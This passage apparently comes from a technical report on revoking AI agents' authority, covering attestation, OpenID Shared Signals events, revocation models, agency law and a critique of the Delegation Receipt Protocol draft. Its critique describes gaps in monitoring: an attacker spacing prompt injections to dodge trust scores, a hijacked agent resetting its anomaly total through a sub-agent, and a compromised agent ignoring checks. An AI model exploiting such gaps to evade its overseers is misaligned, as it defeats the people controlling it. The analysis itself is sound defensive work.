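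Operators of any verifier can test for the same gap without reading its code. They save the evidence from one session, submit it in the next and see whether the verifier rejects it.

### When an attestation key may be in the wrong hands

A fresh nonce doesn't help if an attacker has the attestation key and can sign a valid response to it. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published two physical attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that recovered attestation keys from server processors. TEE.fail worked even on fully updated machines. Intel and AMD replied that these products don't protect against attackers with physical access to the hardware, and AMD said it did not plan to release a fix.

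This fairly describes what the companies had promised, but many customers use enclaves because they don't trust whoever runs the server. Bodea and colleagues, for example, designed Omega to protect agents from a malicious cloud operator, but they exclude physical attacks, so Omega doesn't protect against an operator who tampers with the hardware.

If a key is stolen, none of the four causes of a downgrade appears until someone discovers the theft. The measurements look right, the evidence is fresh and the platform is up to date, so checking more often doesn't help. The principal has to consider who can get to the machine, and might accept evidence only from servers in data centres run by a known company. Once the manufacturer or the verifier learns that a key has leaked, it should stop accepting that key immediately, because evidence signed with it can't be trusted.

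### Choosing a response

The right response depends mainly on the cause, because an expired certificate and a tampered program call for very different treatment.

| What the verifier finds | First response | What lets the agent continue |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence has expired | Attest again | A good new result |
| An advisory has lowered the rating | Withdraw sensitive tools | A patch and a new attestation |
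| A measurement is unknown | Suspend | An explanation for the change and a good new result |
| The hardware key is revoked, or someone has confirmed tampering | Revoke | A sound machine and a new token |

Attesting again takes a few seconds and needs no human decision. It is the obvious response when evidence has expired, but it does little good after a security advisory, because the server will get the same low rating until somebody patches it. The gateway should hold sensitive calls while it waits for the new result. If the server doesn't respond, the gateway has to treat that as a failure, or an attacker could keep the old rating by blocking the check.

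Withdrawing sensitive tools lets the agent continue with harmless work. The payroll agent could still look up public tax rates but not open salary records. This response suits a lowered rating, which means an attack has become easier, not that one has taken place. But it doesn't protect salary records the agent has already read into memory. If the flaw exposes memory, the operator should also end the session and clear the agent's memory.

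Suspension is better than revocation when the verifier can't tell what has changed, because the issuer can lift it if the change proves harmless. The suspension needs a time limit, after which the issuer revokes the token. Otherwise, an agent that nobody is investigating could keep a token that can still be reactivated.

Revocation is necessary when an attacker may have controlled the machine, since the attacker may have copied the token and any passwords stored with it. As at Salesloft and Vercel, revoking the token leaves those passwords valid, so the operator has to replace them too. The principal can then start the agent on another machine, which has to pass its own attestation before the issuer gives it a token.

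In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) use a similar scale of responses in AEGIS, a system for agents on supercomputers. They use "attestation" to mean signed reports of what an agent does, such as which files it opens, rather than measurements of an enclave. For a minor violation, AEGIS slows the agent down. For more serious ones, it withdraws file access, then suspends the job, and finally ends it and revokes its credentials. With reports every second, it detected all four types of attack the team implemented, typically in under a second. An enclave's measurements can't provide this kind of evidence, so an operator could use both and respond more severely when both indicate a problem. An unknown measurement followed by a burst of unusual file access is much stronger grounds for revocation than either alone.

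Automatic responses also depend on which field the gateway reads. When Sokolov changed the recorded outcome, Veraison gave the software a score of 33, which is in the warning range, but rated the evidence as a whole contraindicated. A gateway that withdraws tools on a warning and suspends on a contraindicated rating would withdraw tools if it read the software score, but suspend if it read the overall rating. Sokolov left the discrepancy for Veraison's maintainers to settle. Until they do, using the worse of the two values is safer.

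### Routine updates also change measurements

The main practical objection to this trigger is that it will mostly catch maintenance work. Security patches and malicious code both change the hash, so a new hash doesn't show which one was installed. If a server receives 12 updates a year and an attacker tampers with it once in ten years, there are 120 harmless changes for each malicious one. A rule that revokes the token after every change would be wrong more than 99% of the time, and administrators might start to delay security patches to avoid interrupting the agents.

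The objection is a good reason not to revoke a token just because a measurement has changed, but a weaker reason to ignore measurements. The operator usually knows about an update in advance and can give the verifier the new version's reference value before installing it. The update then passes, and only unexpected changes raise an alarm. If the operator forgets this step for one update in 20, there are six false alarms for each real attack. At that rate, suspending the agent while someone investigates is acceptable.

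During the rollout, the verifier has to accept both the old and new versions, since some servers will update before others. The operator should then remove the old version from the accepted list by a set date. Otherwise, an attacker could reinstall it, with the flaw the patch was meant to fix, and still pass attestation.

Many updates to the underlying software take effect only after a restart, which ends the session anyway. The operator can let the agent finish its current task, restart the server and have the agent attest again. Tools and system prompts are harder to manage because developers change them more often and without restarting the machine. In ATI, even correcting a comma in the system prompt changes its hash. Developers can avoid most false alarms by automatically updating the approved record whenever they release a new prompt. But this makes the release process a target, because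 an attacker who controls it can add a malicious prompt to the approved record, and the agent will then pass every check.

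## Principal signals: how a person's or organisation's withdrawal reaches the agent

The fourth trigger is a principal signal, a message that the principal has withdrawn or can no longer direct the agent. Someone has to report this because the gateway usually can't detect it. When a customer changes her mind, an employee resigns or an account holder has a stroke, the agent's next tool call looks just like the one before. Some principal signals are much clearer than others.

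### Which signals end the agent's authority

| Signal | Does it plainly end the agent's authority? |
|---|---|
| The principal withdraws consent | Yes, for everything the withdrawal covers |
| The principal logs out | No, because she may have left the agent to finish a task |
| The principal changes a password or other credential | No, because the change may be routine |
| Somebody disables the principal's account | For the time being, since the account may come back |
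| The principal leaves her job | Yes for the employer's data and money, no for her own |
| The principal loses the capacity to make decisions | Not if she has arranged for the authority to continue |
| The principal dies | Usually, though the date on which it ends can depend on who knows |

Logging out is the hardest everyday case because it doesn't show whether the person wants the agent to stop. Suppose an analyst asks an agent at 18:00 to compare 4,000 supplier contracts overnight, then logs out and goes home. If the gateway treats the logout as a withdrawal, the task stops almost as soon as it starts. But if it ignores every logout, the agent keeps running even when someone logs out because the agent has done something alarming. The system should therefore let the analyst choose, when she assigns the task, whether it continues after she logs out. The system can then give the agent its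 own session, ending at 07:00, and provide a separate stop button.

Credential changes vary just as much. Someone who registers a second security key has made her account safer, and her agents can carry on. If she resets her password after a phishing attack, the issuer should suspend all agents on the account until she has reviewed them. The thief may have used the account to authorise an agent of his own, and the new password doesn't necessarily cancel that agent's token.

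Whether an agent loses authority when its principal leaves a job depends on where that authority came from. Bucci and Lu list roles, contracts and legal instruments among the sources of a person's authority, and an agent can exercise only the authority its principal holds. An employee who books company travel has that power through her job, so her agent loses it when she leaves. The same agent may also manage her private calendar, and her authority over that doesn't change. If one token covers both tasks, the employer can't revoke the agent's access to travel booking without also revoking its access to her calendar.

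### Shared Signals and CAEP

Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues (2025), in *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0*, define a common way for organisations to send each other news about accounts and sessions. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online login, publishes the framework. If the gateway subscribes to the analyst's login system, a signal travels as follows:

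1. The gateway, as the receiver, sets up a stream of events with the login system, which is the transmitter.
2. Something changes, for example when an administrator ends the analyst's session.
3. The transmitter writes a message that states the type of event and its subject, and signs it.
4. The transmitter pushes the message to the gateway, or the gateway polls for new messages.
5. The gateway checks the signature and the sender, works out which of its sessions or agents the message concerns, and acts on it.

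The message is a "security event token", but it doesn't grant access. Its subject can be a person, a device, an application, a whole organisation or a "robotic" user, so a login system could also report on the agent.

Two companion specifications define most of the events. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) covers changes during a session, and *OpenID RISC Profile Specification 1.0* (Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination; Scurtescu, Backman and colleagues, 2025) covers account security. Seven of the events matter most for agents. The right-hand column is only a suggestion, because the framework lets each deployment decide whether to treat an event as information or as an order.

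| Event | What it reports | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Session revoked (CAEP) | A session has ended early | Stop the agent if it depended on that session |
| Credential change (CAEP) | Someone has created, changed, revoked or deleted a credential | Continue if the change is routine |
| Token claims change (CAEP) | A fact stated in a token, such as the user's role, has changed | Compare the agent's scope with the new role |
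| Risk level change (CAEP) | The subject's risk rating is now low, medium or high | Withdraw sensitive tools if it is high |
| Account disabled (RISC) | The account is out of use but may return | Suspend |
| Account purged (RISC) | The account is permanently gone | Revoke |
| Credential compromise (RISC) | The transmitter has found a compromised credential | Suspend until the principal has reviewed her agents |

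CAEP's other four events report a new session, a session still in use, a change to a stronger or weaker login method, and a device that starts or stops meeting security rules.

Neither specification has an event for withdrawn consent, the end of a job, incapacity or death. RISC does have "opt-out" events, but they cover a user's choice to stop services exchanging RISC events about her account. A gateway that treated one as a withdrawal of consent would wrongly revoke the agent's authority.

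The transmitter therefore has to translate these signals into events that do exist. SailPoint's *Shared Signals Framework SSF* documentation describes a service that monitors a person's identity record for changes and sends session-revoked events when certain conditions hold. A company could use such a service to signal a departure, but the gateway would receive the same type of event for a resignation as for any other ended session. CAEP has optional fields for the reason and for who started the change, but the reason is free text written for people, so software can't reliably act on it.

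*CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) is a draft that sets minimum requirements for products. It treats logout and session revocation as one use case with one event, which makes the overnight task harder to protect. The transmitter must state a reason, again as text for administrators.

An event's subject can limit which sessions it affects. One of CAEP's examples names a user, her device and her organisation, and such an event applies only to sessions that match all three. A logout event that names the analyst and her laptop doesn't affect an agent running on a server, but one that names only her can cover every session she has. The draft profile requires products to support subjects identified by an email address or an account identifier. CAEP's examples use opaque identifiers for sessions, which the profile requires products to support only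 in test messages. A product that meets only the minimum requirements may therefore be able to report who logged out but not from which session.

A company could add its own field to the event to name the agent to stop. If it marks the field as critical, a receiver that can't process the field must discard the whole event, so an older gateway would let the agent carry on. If the field isn't critical, the same gateway may ignore it and stop everything the user has running, which is a better mistake in a revocation than leaving the agent running.

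Events also take time to arrive. CAEP lets the transmitter state both when the change happened and when it wrote the message. In one of the specification's invented examples, these times are 168 seconds apart, long enough for an agent that makes 20 calls a minute to make 56. Stating the time of the change is optional, but operators should require it because they can't measure this part of the exposure window without it.

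### Revoking everything a user has authorised

A Shared Signals event notifies the receiver that something has happened. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) instead proposes a direct request to the issuer, in which an outside party, such as a security tool or a separate login provider, names a user. The issuer should then revoke all of that user's tokens and require her to log in again before it creates new ones.

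The older revocation standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues requires the client to submit a particular token. With Parecki's request, nobody needs a copy of the token or even needs to know that it exists. This is useful after an account theft, when the principal may not know which agents the thief authorised.

It also revokes every agent's tokens at once, so if the analyst has 12 agents, the one comparing contracts loses its tokens with the rest. Her next login shows that she controls the account again, but she may not want every agent back, so the issuer should ask her about each one. The two mechanisms work best together. Parecki's request changes the issuer's record, and a Shared Signals event notifies any gateways that verify tokens locally.

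The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page lists the Shared Signals Framework, CAEP and RISC as final specifications, approved on 2 September 2025. The CAEP interoperability profile is still a draft. Its public review opened in July 2026, but on 15 September the working group agreed to change the text and restart the reviews, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026). The new reviews last 75 days in total, so the profile can't become final before the end of November. Parecki submitted Global Token Revocation to the IETF as an individual. The IETF hasn't endorsed it, and the draft expired in August 2026.

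Products can already exchange these events. The OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* reports that eight implementations worked with the final specifications at the Authenticate 2025 conference. This result doesn't show how quickly an agent stops. The Keycloak experiments described later measure the delivery of a CAEP event.

### What a revocation should take with it

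Revoking one token may not stop the work if the agent has passed authority to sub-agents or has the same permission from someone else. *Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) classifies types of revocation by three independent choices.

Suppose a finance director lets an agent read invoices. She also lets a manager, Ben, grant the same access to others, and he grants it to the same agent. The agent has passed its access to a sub-agent. The director then revokes the agent's access.

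| Choice | Narrower option | Wider option |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Local: the sub-agent keeps its access | Global: the sub-agent loses what it got through the agent |
| Dominance | Weak: Ben's grant to the agent still stands | Strong: Ben's grant goes too, because his right to make it came from the director |
| Resilience | Deletion: Ben can grant access again tomorrow | Negative permission: a recorded ban overrides any new grant until someone lifts it |

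The three choices give eight kinds of revocation. Cascading revocation is the global option and leaves the other two choices open. In the example, a weak global revocation may change nothing, because the agent still has Ben's grant, which can support the sub-agent's access.

The Drift breach shows why resilience matters. Salesforce first revoked the tokens, a deletion that administrators could undo the same day. Disabling the app a week later worked like a negative permission.

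After a theft, the widest option on all three counts is usually right. When a customer changes her mind, a global deletion of her own grant is enough, and she remains free to return. An employee's departure may call for a local revocation. If her agent coordinates five others that pay the company's suppliers, a cascade would stop the payments too, so the company may prefer to take her place as the source of their authority. With the chained tokens that Niyikiza proposes, the company would have to give the five agents new tokens first, because a gateway that checks for revoked links would reject the old ones.

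A cascade also depends on good records. MacGuire counts cascading revocation among the main structural properties of xChk, his approval service. But xChk doesn't automatically build the delegation chains in its tokens, and the companies that connect to it have to supply the details. A service that relied on the token alone could therefore miss a link.

Even a complete cascade of revocations ends only the authority that the principal delegated. Bucci, Caballero and Karp accept in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* that a delegate may combine this authority with permissions of its own. A sub-agent with its own key to a data service keeps that key after the cascade, and its operator has to decide whether the sub-agent should still use the key for this task.

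### When several parties claim the right to revoke

In the Vercel case, the employee gave consent, the company owned the data, Context.ai ran the agent, and Google hosted the account and issued the token. Each had some reason to be able to stop the agent.

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) analyse part of this conflict with an economic model in which a user, an agent provider and a platform all invest before they know how they will share the gains. If the platform may exclude any agent, it can later demand a larger share by threatening to do so. The user and the agent provider expect this and invest less. If the user has an unconditional right to use an agent, the provider spends too little on safety, because other people bear some of the harm.

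Zhang and Xu favour a middle course in which agents can earn certification for security, revocability and similar requirements. The platform could still refuse an agent that fails the standard, but no longer merely because it is automated. Their simulations use assumed values, so they illustrate the argument but don't show the size of the benefit. The model also leaves out the employer, who often has the strongest claim.

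Any of the four parties should be able to suspend the agent, because waiting for them to agree lengthens the exposure window. But only the party whose authority the agent uses should be able to restart it. For example, the company can restart its invoicing agent if an employee stops it out of spite on his last day, but an employee can't reconnect the agent to company email after the company cuts it off.

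This rule lets a party with a grudge or a competing product keep suspending the agent. The platform or operator should therefore give a reason for any suspension, and the suspension should lapse after, say, 24 hours unless they produce evidence of a security problem. The rule doesn't settle what happens to shared work that two principals authorised, which a later section covers.

An impostor may also send the signal. Scurtescu and colleagues address a similar risk in RISC, where a hijacker could use the opt-out to stop warnings about an account he has just taken over. So services keep exchanging events for a period after a user asks to opt out. A waiting period would also suit requests to restore an agent or widen its scope. A request to stop should take effect at once, since a false one usually means only some lost work.

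### When the principal can no longer direct the agent

These signals all depend on someone being able to send them. An agent that pays an elderly man's bills will keep paying them after he develops dementia, and by then a scammer may be telling him what instructions to give. The agent lacks information that Bucci and colleagues call "subject agency state", meaning how far the person behind a delegation can currently authorise, redirect or revoke it. Their threat model, an editor's draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, sets out five states.

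| State | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Normal | Follow current instructions |
| Temporarily unavailable, for example asleep or travelling | Continue under earlier instructions |
| Impaired | Take only actions approved in advance for this state; hold new instructions |
| Unresponsive | Act under a person the principal chose in advance |
| Permanently incapacitated | Act under that person's full legal authority, following the principal's earlier wishes |

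The analyst's overnight task falls under the second state, so it would continue. The states also apply to everyone further down the chain. If a capable director delegates through a manager who then falls seriously ill, the manager's agents need the same check.

Bucci and colleagues expect that the Shared Signals Framework and CAEP could carry such a signal, but no standard specifies who should produce it or how. They propose inferring the state from a person's presence, responsiveness and departures from usual behaviour, but do not say who has the authority to make that judgement.

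Silence alone is a poor test of whether someone is incapacitated. Suppose 10,000 people use an agent that hands over control after 14 days without contact. If 300 of them a year take a long trip without announcing it and 20 become incapacitated, about 94% of the hand-overs are mistakes. Bucci and colleagues want the transition to happen without a human decision at the time, but it would be safer to suspend new commitments after 14 days and ask the chosen person to confirm what has happened before taking over.

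The rule for the impaired state has a flaw too. If the system holds all new instructions, it also holds an instruction to stop, so a man whom the software has wrongly classified as confused could be unable to switch off his own agent. The system should normally accept any instruction that narrows the agent's authority, whatever state it has assigned to him. For exceptions, such as an agent that orders essential medicine, the principal could name a person in advance who must confirm a cancellation.

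Death isn't one of the five states.

### When authority ends in agency law

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises the common-law rules of agency in the United States, including those on when an agent's authority ends. Courts often follow it but don't have to. It treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them and reserves "agent" for persons, so its rules can apply to the company that runs an AI agent, but to the AI agent itself only by analogy.

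Actual authority is what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants it to do. It ends as follows:

- **Revocation.** The principal may revoke at any time, even after promising not to, apart from certain powers given as security or otherwise irrevocable. The revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it.
- **Changed circumstances.** Authority ends when the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree.
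- **Loss of capacity.** Authority ends when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable. A written instrument, such as a durable power of attorney, can keep it alive.
- **Death.** Authority ends when the agent has notice of the death. Under the older common-law rule it ended at once, even if nobody knew.

An agent has notice of a fact if it knows the fact or has reason to know it. Since software can't know anything in the legal sense, the question for an AI agent would probably be when its operator had notice. An operator that ignored repeated account-disabled events would find it hard to claim it had no notice.

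The capacity rule takes effect later than the restrictions in the threat model, which begin when an impairment is suspected and may be temporary. The two are compatible because a principal can agree in advance that an agent should do less when she seems unwell, long before a court would say that its authority had ended.

An agent's apparent authority can outlast its actual authority. Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal did or said, that the agent may act for the principal. It ends only when that belief is no longer reasonable. Suppose a customer gives her agent a token to show to shops, and later tells the agent's operator, at 10:00, to stop all purchases. At 10:05 the agent orders a $400 chair from a shop that doesn't know about the instruction. The agent had no actual authority, but because of the token the customer might still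 owe the shop $400 and have to recover it from the operator. The shop would have a much weaker claim if it had received a session-revoked event about that agent at 10:02.

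## A draft that combines triggers: the Delegation Receipt Protocol

The systems described so far each handle only some of the four triggers, so an operator must combine several to cover all four. Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, proposes a single procedure that checks the agent's scope, model and recent behaviour, as well as the user's account, before every action, but it does not include a spending limit.

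The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, and has no status as a standard. The latest version, number 10, dates from 13 June 2026 and expires in December. Nelson works at Authproof, which markets a hosted version with a free tier, so he has a commercial interest in the protocol. He asked for comments on the draft in *Individual Submission* (2026), a message to an IETF mailing list.

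### A receipt that the user signs

The protocol mainly concerns the user's trust in the operator, the company that builds and runs the agent. An ordinary OAuth login doesn't cover the instructions the operator gives the agent. If the operator changes those instructions, the user has no independent record of what she agreed to.

Nelson replaces the usual delegated token with a receipt that the user signs herself. For an agent that reads her email and adds meetings to her calendar, the process runs as follows:

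1. The operator shows her its instructions, the proposed scope and the period of validity.
2. She reviews them and signs the receipt with her private key.
3. The signed receipt goes to a public log.
4. The log records the time, which comes from a separate timestamp service, and returns proof of the entry.
5. The agent may start work once the log has confirmed the entry.

The receipt contains a hash of the operator's instructions. If the operator changes a single word, the hash no longer matches and the gateway must refuse every action.

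Each log entry contains a hash of the one before it, so anyone who alters or removes an entry in the middle breaks the chain. The chain doesn't prevent the log's keeper from cutting off the newest entries, which may include a revocation, or from showing different versions to different people. Nelson recommends that operators also submit summaries to an independently monitored log.

In the abstract of the first version, submitted in April 2026, Nelson claimed that the protocol "removes the operator as a trusted third party". In version 10 he claims only that it reduces reliance on the operator, which is more accurate because the operator still runs the software that makes the checks. A compromised agent program could request a check and then ignore the result. Nelson therefore wants two further layers: an enclave around the agent, and a filter in the operating system that blocks file and network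 access outside the receipt's scope. He considers the enforcement complete only with all three layers.

### The fifteen checks

Before each action, the gateway runs up to 15 checks in the order numbered in the table and refuses the action at the first failure. Several checks apply only if the receipt contains the relevant optional field.

| Trigger or purpose | Checks |
|---|---|
| Validity of the receipt | No revocation (1), genuine signature (2), current date within the period of validity (3), no replay of the receipt (10) |
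| Scope and tools | Action on the permitted list (4), no conflict with the user's prohibitions (5), same program as approved (6), same tool definitions (11), expected tool output (12), trusted source of the instruction (13), narrower scope than the parent receipt (14) |
| Integrity | Same operator instructions (7), same model and settings (8) |
| Session risk | Acceptable scores for the session and the action (9) |
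| User's account | Same roles and permissions (15) |
| Spending limit | None |

Revocation comes first so that a revoked receipt fails at once, whatever else is true of it.

The scope lists permitted operations and resources, such as "read" and "email", and the gateway refuses everything else. The user can add prohibitions that the operator can't override. The recommended default prohibition is meant to block writing only to resources the scope doesn't list, but the notation can't exempt the listed ones. The draft's sample receipt permits writing to the calendar but also prohibits all writing, so a gateway that follows the published procedure would refuse to add a meeting.

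The check on tool definitions catches a breach that an ordinary scope check would miss. Suppose the user approves a tool that searches her email, and the tool's maker later adds an argument that forwards the results to another address. The tool's name is still on the permitted list, but the hash of the definitions no longer matches, so the gateway refuses the call. Correcting a spelling mistake in one tool's description also changes the hash, so the gateway refuses every call after that too.

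Check 13 is the main defence against prompt injection. A receipt can list the sources whose instructions the agent may act on, such as the user, and the gateway refuses actions that come from any other source. But the gateway skips this check if an action has no source label, and the draft doesn't require one. AgentCap's declared intent has a similar weakness.

Nelson also proposes a way to choose the scope. The agent runs in a simulation with invented data, and the software records each operation it tries. The user then reviews a plain-language summary and removes any operations she doesn't want to allow. This should produce narrower permissions than guessing in advance, though a trial run can miss an operation that the agent needs only once a month. An optional "guided mode" approves the result automatically, which skips the user's review that gives the method most of its value.

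### No limit on money

The draft defines no spending limit, either per payment or in total. An operator could put a maximum amount in the optional field for restrictions on a tool's arguments, but none of the 15 checks adds up payments.

The simulation does mark payments as risky, and the scope it drafts denies them by default. A user who permits payments and wants a budget needs a separate ledger, like those Schrock and Wang propose.

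### Provider updates and model substitution

A receipt can commit the operator to a particular model. The commitment is a hash of five values joined together:

H(model name ‖ model version ‖ hash of system prompt ‖ hash of settings ‖ hash of receipt)

The gateway calculates it again before the agent runs. If the result differs, the gateway compares the individual values to find out what changed.

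| What changed | Classification | Default response |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name, the system prompt or the settings | Malicious substitution | Refuse every action |
| Only the model's version | Provider update | Stop until the user accepts the change |

The distinction matters because many operators rent a model from a provider, which may update it without changing its name. If every update counted as an attack, the provider's routine maintenance would repeatedly shut down honest agents. An operator who wants a fixed version can still block all updates.

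The classification shows which label changed, but it is weak evidence of motive. Correcting a typo in the system prompt is classified as malicious. If an operator puts a different model behind the old name and gives it a new version number, that is classified as a provider update, and the user may accept it as routine.

The hash also leaves out the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If an operator retrains the model but keeps its name and version, the commitment still matches, even though Nelson presents the check as a defence against this kind of swap. A separate enclave measurement includes a hash of the model and might detect the change, but an operator who rents a model usually can't hash its weights.

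As written, the definitions are also circular. The commitment includes the receipt's hash, and the receipt's hash covers the commitment, so nobody can calculate either one first. An implementation has to leave one out of the other.

### Account changes and CAEP events

The gateway can learn about changes to the user's account in two ways. The first is an optional hash in the receipt, which covers her roles, groups and permissions when she signed. If her current ones produce a different hash, the default is to allow the action and recommend re-authorisation, and the operator's software must not block the action on that recommendation alone. If a company moves an employee out of its finance team, her agent can therefore keep reading invoices until somebody acts on the recommendation or the receipt expires. For company data, the receipt should specify the stricter option, which refuses the action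 if the hashes differ.

The gateway can also receive events through CAEP, the OpenID standard for reporting changes during a session. The draft covers two events, a terminated session and a changed credential, and both revoke the receipt immediately. This is stricter than the response to changed roles, and sometimes too strict. The analyst who logs out at 18:00 would lose her overnight task if the login system reported the logout as a terminated session. A user who replaces her security key would lose every agent whose receipt was listed in the event.

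In many deployments the event would not revoke anything, because it has to contain the receipt's identifier and a login system normally reports only on a user or a session. If the software finds no identifier, it just logs the event. The draft also names the first event "session.terminated", while CAEP's own event is "session revoked". Software that recognises only the draft's two names must ignore events with other names, so the operator would need to add a translation.

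### What the session scores allow

The gateway keeps two scores for each session. The trust score starts at 100, falls when the software detects an anomaly and recovers by 0.01 after each normal action. The anomaly total starts at zero, rises with each anomaly and by 0.001 every second, and never falls.

With the default settings, one detected prompt injection costs 0.8 points. The agent is suspended when its trust score falls below 10, so on that score alone the number of detections n must satisfy:

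100 − 0.8n < 10, so n > 112.5

Suspending the agent takes 113 detected injections. Less serious anomalies deduct even fewer points. A suspicious delay deducts 0.2 points, so suspension would take 451 of them.

The session closes permanently when the anomaly total reaches 90. If t is the session's age in seconds, the condition for a session with n detected injections is:

0.8n + 0.001t ≥ 90

Without any anomalies, the session closes after 90,000 seconds, or 25 hours. Each detected injection makes it close 800 seconds earlier, a little over 13 minutes. After an eight-hour working day, elapsed time alone accounts for 28.8 points, and 77 detections would close the session.

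The second score, the anomaly total, is meant to stop a patient attacker. Eighty normal actions restore the trust lost to one injection, so an attacker who leaves that many between attempts never pushes the trust score below 99.2. But the anomaly total keeps rising, and at 20 calls a minute the session would close at the 87th detected injection, after nearly six hours. AgentCap has no comparable limit because its score recovers from old anomalies.

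But 87 is far too many. The scales seem mismatched, since the penalties for anomalies run from 0 to 1 while the scores run to 100. The settings let an operator correct the trust score by multiplying each penalty by 100. Two detected injections would then suspend the agent, but so would five suspicious delays, which an honest agent might well produce. The multiplier doesn't affect the anomaly total. To tighten that, the operator has to lower its limit of 90, but then the passage of time alone brings the total to the limit sooner, unless the operator also lowers the amount added per second.

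The default settings also make suspension permanent, although the user is supposed to be able to reverse it by re-authorising the agent. Each anomaly lowers the trust score by the same amount as it raises the anomaly total. By the time trust has fallen below 10, the total must therefore be above 90, so the session has already closed, and re-authorisation can't reopen it.

In the draft's data format, time adds zero to the anomaly total instead of 0.001. Software built from the format alone would therefore not count time, but it would still have to end the session after 25 hours because of a separate limit on session length.

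### The score for a single action

The gateway can respond to an injection long before the 113th detection, because it also scores each action separately. It adds points for suspicious features, requires explicit approval at 40 points and blocks the action at 70.

| Feature of the action | Points |
|---|---|
| Prompt-injection pattern | 40 |
| Social security or credit card number | 35 each |
| Access key for another service | 30 |
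| Sensitive data going to an outside address | 30 |
| More than 10 actions of the same type within a minute | 25 |
| Mention of a password | 25 |
| Random-looking text, such as a secret key | 20 |
| First contact with an outside address | 15 |
| More than 50 actions in the session | 15 |
| New type of permission, or action at the edge of the scope | 10 each |

One injection pattern is therefore enough to require approval. An attempt to send a credit card number to a new outside address scores 80 (35 for the number, 30 for the outside transfer and 15 for the first contact), and the gateway blocks it. When the trust score falls below 30, the gateway also multiplies the attempt's score. At a trust score of 29, the multiplier is 1.71, which raises a harmless-looking score of 25 to about 43.

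The thresholds depend on how sensitive the data is. For public data, both rise by 10 points, so an action with one injection pattern and no other suspicious feature goes through. Public data means anything that doesn't match a more sensitive category, which probably includes hidden instructions on an ordinary web page. For confidential data, the approval threshold must be "at most 40", but it is already 40 by default.

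Busy agents have the opposite problem. Suppose an agent reads 20 invoices a minute, and the invoices count as internal company data. From the 11th read, each action scores 25 points for frequency, and after the 50th it scores another 15 for session length. The total is then 40, so the agent needs approval for every invoice less than three minutes into the job. Nobody would read 20 requests a minute, so the operator would have to raise the frequency limit for this agent, and might be tempted to turn the scoring off.

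Nelson describes the risk evaluation as the last check, but the published procedure runs it ninth and stops there if the action needs approval. The gateway therefore asks for approval before it has checked the tool definitions or the source of the instruction. Software that treats the approval as final permission would skip six checks, so it should restart the procedure after an approval and run the rest.

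### What pauses an agent and what ends its session

| Event | Effect | What lets the agent continue |
|---|---|---|
| The receipt has less than five minutes left, or trust falls below 50 | The gateway can recommend re-authorisation | The agent doesn't have to stop |
| The user's roles change | The same recommendation by default | The agent doesn't have to stop, unless the receipt blocks such changes |
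| The agent requests an action outside its scope | The gateway refuses that action | A new receipt for that one action |
| An action scores from 40 to 69 | The gateway holds that action | Explicit approval |
| The provider updates the model | All actions stop | The user's acceptance of the update |
| Trust falls below 10 | Suspension | Re-authorisation, if the anomaly total is still below its limit |
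| The anomaly total reaches 90 | The session closes | A new receipt and session |
| The session reaches 25 hours | The session closes | Re-authorisation and a new session |
| Somebody revokes the receipt | The session closes | A new receipt |

A receipt for one extra action is similar to the approvals in xChk. The user signs each one and the log records it, but a hijacked agent or a dishonest operator could still wear her down with requests. Nelson recommends a minimum interval between requests but doesn't say how long.

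The draft requires each new receipt to reset the anomaly total to zero. This makes sense after an investigation, because otherwise the agent would stay blocked even after its operator had fixed the problem. But if a user signs a new receipt every morning without reviewing the old session, a persistent attacker starts each day with the total back at zero. The request for a new receipt should at least show the user how the last session ended.

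Agents may be able to reset their anomaly totals without involving the user. An agent can issue a narrower receipt to a sub-agent without the user's signature. The draft starts each new receipt's session at zero and doesn't add up scores across related sessions. A hijacked agent close to its limit could therefore drop one permission it doesn't need and pass the rest to a sub-agent whose total is zero. By default, the draft allows at most three levels of delegation, which limits these resets but doesn't prevent them. A shared anomaly total for the whole chain would prevent them, much as Schrock's shared database does for spending.

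### How a revocation reaches the gateway

A revocation is a signed entry in the same log as the receipt. The exposure window depends on how often the gateway updates its stored copy of these entries. The table assumes 20 calls a minute and the 24-hour period in the draft's sample receipt.

| Setting | Longest delay after the log entry | Calls in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended updates for real-time systems | 60 seconds | 20 |
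| Recommended updates for batch systems | 300 seconds | 100 |
| Oldest stored copy that the default settings permit | 1 hour | 1,200 |
| Offline checks | Until the receipt expires, up to 24 hours | 28,800 |

Offline checks don't cover revocation. The user can prevent this by marking the receipt as needing an online check, and receipts for payments or company data should always be marked this way. The draft needs to reconcile offline checks with its rule against any action whose revocation status the gateway can't confirm, since that rule would exclude them altogether.

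Under the protocol, a gateway that has not received a revocation within 300 seconds should assume a network failure and become stricter. But it can't detect that a revocation is missing if it has no record that one was issued. Failed requests to the log would be a better condition for the rule, because the gateway can detect them.

Revoking an agent's receipt stops its sub-agents only if the user chooses cascading revocation. Otherwise, only that one receipt ends. When a sub-agent presents its own receipt, the gateway checks that the parent receipt has a genuine signature and a wider scope, but not whether the parent is still valid, so the sub-agents keep working if the user forgets to select the cascade.

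The draft is also inconsistent about whose key must sign a revocation. The security section requires the key that signed the original receipt, which is the user's, but the section on revocation authority also allows the operator or a designated platform to revoke. For cascading revocation, the draft again requires the user's key.

The difference matters most when the user has lost her key. The draft tells her to revoke all her receipts immediately, but under the strict rule she needs the lost key to do it. CAEP events have a similar problem because the software is supposed to revoke the receipt while the user is absent. Two gateways could read the same operator-signed log entry and reach opposite decisions. The broader rule is safer, and the draft should apply it to cascades too.

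### Actions in progress

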